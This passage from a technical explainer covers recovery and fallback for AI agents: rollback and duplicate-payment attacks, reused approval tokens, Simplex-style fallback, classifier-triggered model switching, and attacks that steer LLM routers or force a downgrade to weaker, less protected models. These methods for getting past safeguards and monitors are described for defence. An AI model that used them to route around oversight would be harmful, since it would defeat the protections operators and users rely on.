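Restoring only the agent's context was worse than never rolling back. The context no longer included the agent's changes, but they were still in its files. This is the same problem as in the security study, though here it led to an unfinished task rather than a breach.

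The summary greatly improved the results, but it could be a weakness after an attack. It comes from the attempt the agent abandoned, so it might carry a planted instruction or an outdated verdict into the restored state. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this. An operator who rolls an agent back because of a suspected attack should either discard the summary or read it before letting the agent use it.

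AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, and its developers acknowledge that it can't undo network requests or calls to other services. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores files and running programs together and aims to do so within milliseconds, but it can't return a supplier's database to an earlier state either.

### Rechecking approvals after a restore

An agent that resumes from an old state needs to check whether the facts behind its decisions are still true. Suppose a clerk at the invoice company approves a payment on Monday, and on Tuesday the company blocks the supplier for suspected fraud. If staff then restore the agent to Monday's checkpoint, it will find an approved payment waiting and no record of the block.

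*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses almost the same example. Its system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. If the target, the amount or the relevant state has changed, the approval is no longer valid, so blocking the supplier cancels the earlier permission to pay.

If the company clears the supplier on Wednesday, the facts are the same as on Monday, but that doesn't mean Monday's approval should come back into force. In the *Matoi* (2026) design, a fact that returns to its original value can make old evidence relevant again but can't revive permission from an earlier period. When the system reopens saved evidence, it repeats the original checks rather than accepting a stored summary as sufficient.

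Whether an agent should resume also depends on what it will do next. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that the system should decide at the time of the failure whether to permit a particular action from a particular saved state. From the same checkpoint, it may be safe to reread an invoice but unsafe to retry a payment that might already have gone through. If no combination of state and action is acceptable, the system should stop and ask a person.

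Zhang and Liu give the example of a document with an approved version A and a newer version B that failed a check. An agent could restore B exactly, repair it and end up with a correct document. Someone who saw only the result would not know that the agent had started from a rejected version. Zhang and Liu's tests with files confirmed that an accurate restore and a finished task can both hide such a choice. The invoice company should therefore record which checkpoint a recovery used and why, as well as whether the agent finished its work.

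The researchers supplied the rules and the checks in these tests, so the results don't show how a company would write good ones. Zhang and Liu also point out that a system that always refuses to continue would look safe in a test that only includes cases in which it should stop. A fair test needs cases in which the system should continue, too.

No agent can recheck everything outside its boundary, and Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for doing so in the systems they reviewed. A practical approach is to list the facts that each important action relies on and check them just before the action. For a payment, these facts might include the supplier's status, the bank details and the agent's current spending limit. Ideally, the payment service makes the check itself, because a fact could change between the agent's check and the payment.

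Vague wording makes these dependencies harder to find. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances. The most common were "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178). If an agent's saved task is to pay all invoices due today, restoring it on a later day changes which invoices it pays. The agent should save the actual date and the invoice numbers instead.

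### Tying a verdict to the version examined

The malware attack worked because the recorded pass didn't identify which version of the repository had been checked. A checker can prevent this by recording a hash of the repository with its verdict. Suppose the cleaned repository has the shortened hash 7c31e0 and the malicious one has 2ab94d. The release program finds a pass for 7c31e0, but the repository's hash is now 2ab94d, so it refuses to release the repository until the checker has examined it again.

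The comparison has to happen outside the agent's control, and the checker should sign the record so that the agent can't alter it. The record should also include the checker's version, because a later version may detect malware that an earlier one missed.

Human approvals need the same treatment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if it covers exactly what the system then carries out and a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself. Their gateway turns each tool call into a standard description that leaves out the agent's explanation. It shows the details to the user, whose phone signs a hash of them, and then carries out only the action in the stored description.

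The researchers audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents. In eight of them, they could measure how closely an approval was tied to an action. In four of those eight, the action could change after the approval, for instance through the program that resumed the agent or through a stored history. A restore could therefore lead to an action the user never approved, even with the original approval still in place.

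A hash of the command alone would not have stopped the mail-forwarding attack, because the agent sent the same command both times and only the selected mailbox had changed. The approval would have to include the mailbox's address, and the mail service would have to check that address when it carried out the command.

A step that can come out differently each time is harder to control. Wu and colleagues recommend saving details such as the order of the steps, the conditions for success and the relevant software versions, in enough depth to limit what the agent can do on its second attempt. A developer can also save the random choices, so that a repeated test run selects the same tests.

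Rejections need to survive a rollback as well. When the invoice company's fraud check rejects an invoice, it can store the rejection and the invoice's hash in a log that the rollback doesn't change. If the restored agent submits the same invoice again, the check finds the earlier rejection and sends the invoice to a clerk. An attacker who forces ten rollbacks then gets one chance to pass the check instead of ten. The attacker could still change the hash by changing one character in the invoice, so the log should also record the supplier, the amount and the bank account.

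## Repeated actions and reused approvals after a restore

A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number and sends the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then asks a receipt service to confirm the payment. Bob controls that service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The agent's software automatically restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends the transfer again with a new reference number. Because the number is new, the bank treats this as a separate transfer and pays another $500.

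Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ACRFence* to introduce what they call semantic rollback attacks. Bob did not have to break into the bank, alter the checkpoint or plant an instruction in the model's input. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number. Bob could also crash the agent after the second payment and collect a third.

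### Why the bank's duplicate check fails

The bank in the example checks for duplicates using an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Here, the key is the reference number.

Idempotency keys let ordinary programs retry a request without repeating the action. If the connection drops after a program sends a payment request but before the reply arrives, the program has no record of whether the bank received it. If the program saved the key before sending, it can send the same request again with the same key. The bank then returns the first result if it has already paid, or makes the payment if it never received the first request.

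The payment company Stripe offers this service. According to its *Idempotent requests*, Stripe compares a repeated request with the original that used the same key, and returns an error if the details differ. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses the key after deletion as new.

All of this assumes that the second request carries the first request's key. An agent restored to a point before it chose the key has lost it, and the language model writes the whole request again. The new request has the same purpose but may have a different reference number, time or description. Making the model less random does not reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in GPU calculations can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. Reference numbers from a random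 generator will differ whatever the model's temperature.

If the invoice company restores its agent on Monday to a checkpoint from Friday, the 24-hour limit will have passed and Stripe may already have deleted Friday's keys. The agent could then pay twice even if it sends the same request with the same key.

A seller can lose money through a similar weakness. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) examines a protocol that lets agents pay for online services by attaching proof of payment to a web request. If neither the seller nor the company that processes the payment records which payments have been used, a buyer can submit one payment several times and receive the service each time. The buyer can also encode the same payment slightly differently to make it look new. The record therefore has to identify the payment itself, regardless of how the request looks.

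### Testing repeated payments and reused approvals

Zheng and colleagues tested the repeated payment, which they call action replay, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. They simulated the outside services, including a bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent carried out the action twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

Their second attack, authority resurrection, reuses an approval. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code, or token, that proves the approval. After the agent deletes the data, a malicious employee uses the product's rewind feature to return it to the moment just after the approval. The agent again holds a token that looks unused, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

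The attack succeeded in both trials in which the server checked only the token's signature. When the server kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. An auditor would have to compare the approval log with the deletion log to detect the attack, because the approval log contains one genuine approval for the first customer.

These tests were very small and used only one model and one agent program. Based on 95% confidence intervals, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%, and two in two with a rate as low as about 16%. The small sample matters less for the second attack, because a server that checks only the signature will accept a valid token however often it arrives. The main uncertainty is how often an agent would reuse one.

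Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent products and found at least 45 reports of related problems in ordinary use, with at least one for every product. Users of CrewAI reported that agents ran twice and resent emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools can run again when an agent resumes and said the problem was hard to fix. None of the 12 products guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports describe accidents rather than attacks, and some are only loosely related, such as one about an undo command in Cursor that affected other agents' work.

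### Two payments under one approval

Wu and colleagues caused a duplicate payment in LangGraph without relying on a changed reference number. Their agent checks an invoice, gets the user's approval, pays, checks the receipt and records the transaction. The workflow put the payment and the receipt check in one step, so LangGraph could not save a checkpoint between them.

The attack begins after the user approves the invoice and LangGraph saves the approval. The agent pays the invoice, then requests the receipt from a service the attacker controls, which returns an error. The step has not finished, so LangGraph saves no record of the payment. When the agent resumes, its latest checkpoint shows the invoice as approved but unpaid, so it pays again. The payment service accepts the second request because the workflow did not give the payment a fixed idempotency key.

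Splitting the step in two would stop this particular attack, because LangGraph would save the payment before the agent requested the receipt. But a crash could still occur after the bank paid and before LangGraph saved the new checkpoint, and the restored agent could then pay again. If LangGraph recorded the payment before making it, a crash between the two could leave a payment recorded but never made.

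### Why neither order is safe

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that sent payments or messages, or created and changed online resources. They built one version of each workflow that acted before saving its progress and one that saved first. They then caused a failure between the two operations and let the agent resume. A run counted as failed if the agent repeated a completed action or skipped one that had not happened.

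| Action | Workflows | Failed when the agent acted first | Failed when the agent saved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The researchers placed every failure at the worst possible moment. The results show that an agent almost always gets the next step wrong after a crash at that moment, but they don't estimate how often agents pay twice.

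A crash can make the agent pay a supplier twice or not at all, because no single operation updates both the agent's record and the bank's. If the bank makes the payment first, a crash before the agent records it makes the agent pay again. If the agent records the payment first, a crash before the bank makes it leaves the supplier without the money.

Saving more often shortens the gap but cannot remove it. An agent whose record shows "unpaid" may have crashed before the payment or just after it, and the record is the same in both cases. Any rule based only on that record will be wrong in one of them, so the agent needs information from the bank.

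If the bank can't provide it, whether the agent should save before or after acting depends on which mistake is easier to correct. The invoice agent should save before it pays, because an unpaid supplier will probably complain, while one who is paid twice may keep quiet. An agent that sends fire alarms should send the alarm before it saves, because a second alarm does little harm.

### Saving the key before acting

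An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate payment if the agent saves it before paying. The agent first records that it is about to pay a certain invoice with key K, then sends the payment with that key, and finally records the result. If it restarts and finds only the first entry, it can ask the bank what happened to the payment with key K or send the identical request again.

The key also has to stay the same after a restore. If staff return the agent to a checkpoint from before it saved K, the agent will generate a new key. The company can store the keys in a database that the rollback doesn't change, or calculate each key from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier's account number and the invoice number. An ordinary program, not the language model, should calculate the key, so that the same invoice always produces the same one.

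If the key also depended on the payment's description, a restored agent that worded the description differently would get a new key. If the key depended only on the supplier and the amount, the bank would treat two genuine £200 invoices from that supplier as one. A company that pays an invoice in instalments would need to add the instalment number to the key.

A fixed key also exposes some dangerous differences between the original request and a repeated one. If the restored agent misreads the invoice and requests a different amount under the same key, a service like Stripe returns an error. The agent must not then retry with a new key. A clerk should check the first payment before anyone sends another.

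Some services don't accept idempotency keys, and others discard them too soon. Before letting a restored agent pay anyone, the company can compare its list of unpaid invoices with the bank's record of payments since the checkpoint. A payment that the bank is still processing may not be in that record yet, so staff may have to wait to be sure which invoices have been paid.

### Keeping a record of used approvals

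The server that checks an approval token also has to record that the agent has used it, and keep that record where rolling back the agent can't erase it. The server should check the token and mark it as used in one atomic operation. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could submit the token at the same moment, and the server might accept both.

If the server also holds the data that the action changes, it can mark the token as used and change the data in one database transaction. If it has to call another service, it faces the same ordering problem as the agent. Marking the token first is safer, because a crash would then lead to a second approval request instead of an action nobody approved. Tying the approval to one exact action, as described earlier, would stop the employee from redirecting it, but the agent could still repeat the approved payment unless the server recorded that the approval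 had been used.

The server's record can also be returned to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a product that stores passwords and tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after an operator restored a snapshot of Vault's database. So if the invoice company restores its approval server from a backup, it should cancel all outstanding approvals or protect the record with a trusted counter like those described earlier. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that rollback should obey permission rules, so that it cannot give an agent authority the agent no longer has.

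### Replaying the old result or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, for agents that may not repeat a request exactly. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible action and its details in an effect log. The log is outside the recovery boundary, so it still contains the $500 transfer after a restore removes it from the agent's memory.

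When a restored agent calls a tool, ACRFence uses a second language model to compare the call with the log. The model is meant to ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as the reference number and the time, and compare those that reflect the call's purpose, such as the recipient and the amount. ACRFence then does one of three things.

| What the restored agent does | How ACRFence responds |
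|---|---|
| Repeats the same action with different incidental details | Returns the recorded result and does not carry out the action again |
| Asks for a different action, such as a payment to someone else | Blocks it, shows the earlier action and requires an explicit new branch |
| Tries to use an approval it has already used | Warns the agent before it makes the call |

In the example, the agent would receive the bank's original confirmation and continue without paying again. The new branch is for people who rewind an agent because they want it to do something else. Starting a branch doesn't cancel the earlier action. If the user rewinds the agent and tells it to pay Carol instead of Bob, Bob still has his $500, and the user needs to see that before approving the payment to Carol.

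The team had not implemented ACRFence, so its accuracy is unknown, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes or be deceived. If one supplier sent two genuine invoices for the same amount, ACRFence might mistake the second payment for a repeat and return the first confirmation, leaving the second invoice unpaid. An attacker might also phrase a repeated payment to look like a new one. For payments, an ordinary program that compares invoice numbers would be more predictable, but a language model is more useful for tools that have no such number.

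The system can also crash after an action is taken but before it is entered in the effect log. The log should therefore record the intended action first and the result afterwards. If an intended action has no recorded result, staff need to check with the outside service whether it happened.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes REMIT, a software layer in the same family of defences. REMIT works inside the program that runs the agent, so its designers cannot assume that every action passes through it and have to measure how many do. Any effect log has the same limitation, because an agent that can reach the bank by another route can act without leaving an entry.

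### Transactions and compensating actions

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the invoice company kept its payment records and its suppliers' balances in one database, a transaction could update both, and a crash halfway through would leave both unchanged. A transaction can't span an ordinary bank, mail server and booking site, because no common system can commit or cancel the changes at all three.

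The usual alternative is a compensating action, a new action that reverses an earlier one as far as possible. For example, a refund reverses a payment, and a cancellation reverses a hotel booking. Compensation may cost money, and it can fail, for instance if the recipient has already withdrawn the funds. It also can't fully reverse some actions, such as sending an email that reveals a secret.

Delaying an action until the rest of the task has succeeded avoids the need to reverse it. Many systems do this with an outbox, a list of actions that are ready but not yet sent. The agent can prepare all its payments, and a separate program sends them after the checks have passed. A rollback before then can discard the list. The sending program still needs idempotency keys, because it too can crash between sending a payment and recording it.

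### Atomix, Cordon and DART

Three systems from 2026 build on these ideas. Atomix and Cordon control when an agent's actions take effect, and DART checks whether a particular rollback is acceptable.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be reversed or delayed. For an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email, Atomix makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds the email until the whole group of actions is ready to become final, and meanwhile tells the agent that the email is queued. If several agents are working on the same order, it also waits for any earlier work on that order to finish.

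The researchers tried to make Atomix send emails it should have held back. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, such as a timeout or a failed tool.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

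Every method delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix stopped the wrong emails without blocking the right ones. Two older methods also sent no emails they shouldn't have, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In one of the older methods, the tool reserves an action and carries it out only after a confirming request. The second row of the table shows how much Atomix depends on the developer labelling each tool correctly.

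Atomix did not clearly complete more tasks than simply restoring a checkpoint. On 30 customer service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, it completed 57% without leftover or duplicate effects, one task more than checkpoints (53%). A separate test used only failures in which the tool had acted but the agent received an error, as in the duplicate payment attacks. With 10% of calls failing, Atomix completed 63% of tasks, checkpoints 57% and an unprotected agent 30%. In both tests, the difference between Atomix and checkpoints could easily be chance.

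Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix protects against duplicate retries only within a single running process. They don't claim that an action will happen exactly once across several machines. They checked Atomix's behaviour after a crash only with small software tests. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, Atomix may complete the first and fail on the second.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outside actions in an outbox, then examines everything together before any of it takes effect. This can reveal problems that individual actions don't show, such as when an agent reads a secret from a log, summarises it and is about to post it in a chat. Each approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

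After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an action it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it leaves the action for a person to investigate. This prevents most duplicate payments but may leave a supplier waiting for payment.

In the main test, an unprotected agent completed a harmful action in all 45 risky tasks. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's designers built the tasks, which involved leaked secrets, dangerous file changes and mass deletions, not repeated payments. Cordon also passed all 15 checks that a task could continue after a rollback, while two common ways of restoring files with Git passed none. Those checks used fixed sequences of steps with no language model, so they don't test what happens when a model writes a different request. If a person approved every risky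 action, the average task took 23% longer, including the wait for approval.

Cordon protects only the actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. An unsupported plug-in could still send a payment directly.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that proposes meeting times in one part of its task, then picks one and sends the invitations in another. The agent then discovers that the proposed times came from an outdated calendar. It can roll back the first part and repeat it, but the invitations have already gone out and may refer to a time that is no longer among the proposed times.

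DART identifies the part that failed and looks for that part's latest checkpoint that meets two main conditions. No completed later work may depend on the results the rollback would undo, and the rollback must not cross an action the developer has marked as irreversible. If no checkpoint qualifies, DART blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task.

Of 47 recoveries examined, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. The researchers judged none of the 35 unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary, though with only 35 allowed recoveries, the true rate of unsafe decisions could still be as high as about 10%. In one scheduling test, LangGraph's ordinary restore failed, while DART recovered by repeating a single step. Rerunning the whole task also worked but repeated about 25 steps. LangGraph's restore succeeded in a similar navigation test, so whether it fails depends on what later steps have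 already used.

Rerunning the whole task could repeat every payment the invoice agent had made, so it would not be safe for that agent, although Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as safe but wasteful. DART would need idempotency keys or an effect log to make this last resort safe. DART also relies on people to define the parts of each task and mark the irreversible actions, and it responds only to failures that the software can detect.

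| System | What it aims to guarantee | Main result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Irreversible actions wait until the group is final, and reversible ones are undone after a failure | 0 of 500 emails wrongly sent | Correct labels for every tool, and all calls passing through it |
| Cordon | Nothing takes effect until the whole task passes its checks, and doubtful actions are not resent | Stopped 45 of 45 risky tasks | Tools whose effects it can observe |
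| DART | A partial rollback doesn't invalidate completed later work | 0 of 35 allowed rollbacks judged unsafe | Reviewed task boundaries and detectable failures |

The results come from different tests, so they don't show which system is safest. Atomix's test of tools that act but return an error is the closest to the $500 transfer. Holding the transfer back would stop Bob from crashing the agent between the payment and the save, but the agent then couldn't check the receipt within the same transaction, because the payment wouldn't have happened yet. The invoice company would have to check receipts in a separate task, where a crash could no longer trigger another payment.

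## Fallback to another model or a simpler controller

Suppliers still expect to be paid while the invoice company works out which payments went through and which state to restore. In the meantime, the company can fall back on the simple payment program and the clerk.

A fallback consists of a monitor that checks for signs that the main system has failed or become unsafe, a rule that determines when those signs justify a switch, and a substitute that then takes over. At the invoice company, the monitor could compare each payment with its order, and the rule could be to switch after two mismatches in an hour. An attacker can deceive the monitor so that the switch never happens, trigger a switch when nothing is wrong, or exploit a weakness in the substitute.

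### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have the same problem with aircraft and robots, where the best controller is often too complex to verify. In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

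In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is unverified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

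Sorting is a convenient example because an answer is much easier to check than to produce. A system often can't tell whether a flight command is correct, but it can check whether the backup controller could still recover after the command is carried out. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The newer software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

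### When to switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A rule that switches to the fallback only after something has gone wrong would therefore act too late. The switch has to happen while the system is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.

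Let A be the set of acceptable states, such as all those in which the car has not hit the wall. Let S be the part of A within which the substitute can keep the system indefinitely. If x is the current state, u is the main controller's proposed command and F(x, u) is the predicted next state, the rule is

if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u; otherwise, carry out the substitute's command.

If the system starts in S, it stays there, because any command that the rule accepts keeps it in S, and so does the substitute. This holds whatever the main controller proposes, even if an attacker controls it, provided the prediction is accurate and the rest of the design works.

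For a car travelling at speed v, at distance d from the wall, with brakes that slow it at rate a, S contains the states in which v² ≤ 2ad. If v is 20 metres per second and a is 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop.

A rule that switches to the fallback too early also causes problems. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system on F-16 jets that levels the wings and pulls up when a crash is imminent. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out and was diving toward the ground. During its development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery.

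The size of S matters too, because the main controller can operate freely only inside it. A substitute that engineers can prove safe in only a few states will take over often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by calculating the safe region for the current circumstances while the robot is running. The design kept its safety guarantee when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

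### Late switches, bad sensors and shared faults

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that checks the car every half second may detect a problem 10 metres late, so the rule needs to switch to the fallback at 35 metres from the wall instead of 25. If the switch comes at 20 metres, the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20), or about 9 metres per second. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly base the margin on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

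The rule also depends on the measured state, which may differ from the true one. If a faulty or tampered sensor reports 50 metres when the wall is 20 metres away, the rule lets the car keep going. A bad sensor can also make the substitute dangerous. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a navigation failure must not cause the F-16 system to roll the jet upside down and pull it towards the ground. The system therefore doesn't act if it detects a failure in the equipment it relies on, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

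A shared fault can disable both the main system and its substitute. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer, an operating system crash stops both.

Even a small shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that the main system and its substitute will be down at once. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as the login service, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often. Two language models can also share a fault that doesn't cause a crash. If the invoice company fine-tuned both on the same falsified invoices, both may approve the same fraud.

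### Why language models don't fit the condition neatly

The invoice company can apply the Simplex condition to some simple risks. Suppose its account holds £50,000 and it owes £30,000 in wages on Friday. A small program can allow a payment p from balance x only if x − p ≥ £30,000. The agent can then pay a £15,000 invoice, but the program holds the next one, for £10,000, until after payday. The wages are safe however badly the agent behaves, as long as every payment goes through the program.

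There is no such formula for whether an invoice is genuine. If the agent pays a fraudster, no fallback can reliably get the money back, so the switch has to happen before the payment. The company must rely on a fraud check that is sometimes wrong, so it can estimate how often the fallback will work but cannot prove that it always will.

Replacing the simple program with a second language model makes the substitute harder to verify too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the substitute is safe. They used neural networks to prevent collisions between F-16s, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. But a program can calculate whether two aircraft will collide, while in most cases it can't calculate whether an answer is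 harmful.

### How Claude moves a request to another model

Anthropic's current Claude models use safety classifiers, automated checks that can stop a request. When a classifier stops a request in Anthropic's apps, the system usually reruns it on a less capable model and tells the user. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* with Anthropic's rules for its Fable models.

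| Model the user chose | What the classifier flagged | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 takes over |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology, chemistry or life sciences | Opus 5 takes over |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 takes over |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology research with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 takes over |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | An attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system blocks the request |

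Companies that build on Claude through its API must enable fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept Anthropic's recommended substitute for each category or name up to three of their own from a permitted list. If a category has no recommended substitute, or the substitute is overloaded, the refusal stands.

Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or its server fails, the API returns an error, which the invoice company has to handle. The company might write code that sends the request to another model. An attacker might be able to trigger this second fallback by overloading the service.

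After a switch, the API keeps sending the conversation to the substitute for about an hour. In the apps, the substitute handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. This avoids repeating a refusal at every turn, but one flagged document can then affect many later answers.

### What the substitute can and cannot do

A substitute model can answer legitimate questions that a classifier flagged by mistake, which often happens in security work. It has its own safety systems, so it may also refuse. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities. A less capable model gives less help to someone designing a weapon, so it may need weaker safeguards on that subject.

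That reasoning doesn't apply to the invoice agent, because a weak model with permission to send £10,000 can send it to a fraudster as easily as a strong one can. The company has to consider what the substitute is allowed to do as well as how capable it is.

The substitute may also know less about the task. Most Claude models cannot read reasoning that a newer model has saved in the conversation, so the API removes it. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the substitute receives only the text of the partial answer. If the agent noted in its saved reasoning why it distrusted a supplier, the substitute may never find out. The company should keep such warnings in a record that both models can read.

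Anthropic also lists gaps that a company can leave in its fallback setup. Fallback settings don't carry over to model calls that a tool makes during the task, and code that retries a failed request may leave them out. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that looks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and substitute answers separately and raising an alert if the numbers diverge.

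### Forced downgrade

In a forced downgrade, an attacker makes a system switch to a less protected substitute. Suppose the invoice company's main system lets through 1% of harmful requests and its substitute lets through 10%. If 2% of requests go to the substitute at random, the combined rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or 1.18%, which is close to the main system's rate. But an attacker who controls the switch can send every harmful request to the substitute, where 10% get through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through rises from 18% on the main system to 88% on the substitute.

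The attacker may not need access to the company's systems. Anthropic says its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web results, so content the user didn't type can cause a switch. Anthropic mentions this to explain unexpected switches, not as a known attack. Still, an invoice agent reads documents from strangers, any of whom could include text that sets off a classifier.

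A substitute that takes over after an alarm also receives a higher share of harmful requests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 200 harmless ones. The substitute then receives 290 requests, of which 31% are harmful, compared with 1% of all requests. The company should therefore test the substitute on the kinds of requests the classifier flags, because a test on ordinary traffic would underestimate how often it gives a harmful answer.

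*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the choice of substitute matters. The simulated agents read planted instructions and sometimes noticed them, and the system switched to a substitute when the agent didn't report an attack. An attacker could therefore cause more switches by making the agent less likely to report one. This lowered the estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when the possible substitutes included one particularly resistant model, but raised it by 2.3 to 8.9 points without that model. These figures are not measurements of a working system, because the simulation combined recordings of separate runs and assumed that the switch came before the agent acted.

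### Attacks on model routers

A router chooses a model for each request, usually to save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. An attacker can exploit a router in the same way as a fallback, though a router is not necessarily one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, a weaker open model. The 250 harmful prompts were 50 questions, each asked directly and in four disguised forms. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

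The researchers then added text to the prompts to steer the router towards Mixtral. In one version, they could see the router's scores while they searched for effective text. In the other, a language model wrote the text without those scores. The table shows how often the whole system gave a harmful answer.

| Router's method | No attack | Attack using the router's scores | Attack without the scores |
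|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The attack on the first router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, so the system became almost as unsafe as Mixtral alone. The other routers were harder to steer, and one attack had a slight opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text makes a request look more complex, which makes a router more likely to choose the stronger model. The attack without scores may be easier here than in practice, because the researchers prepared it using the same four routers they tested.

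The first column may matter more than the attacks, because sending half the prompts to Mixtral was enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from 10.4% to more than 40%. The even split was chosen for the experiment, and both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current service. But the calculation applies to any system whose models differ in how well they resist misuse.

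Even without an attack, a router can send harmful requests to the model an attacker would choose. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), routers sent most of a standard set of harmful requests to the weaker model. A router that judges only difficulty can rate a short harmful question as easy.

Attacks that send requests to the stronger model are more reliable than those that send them to the weaker one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found text that, when added to almost any request, sent it to the stronger model. This worked on both open-source and commercial routers, and it mainly costs the operator money. They also found that filtering out unusual-looking text doesn't defend well against the attack, because an attacker can make the added text look ordinary.

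Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that caught over 99% of the known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 250 false alarms. A new attack designed to avoid the detector might also succeed more often. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes a router that estimates security separately from usefulness and sends security-related requests to safer models. This addresses the cause more directly, although an attacker could try to disguise a security-related request as unrelated to security.

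### Making a forced switch less useful

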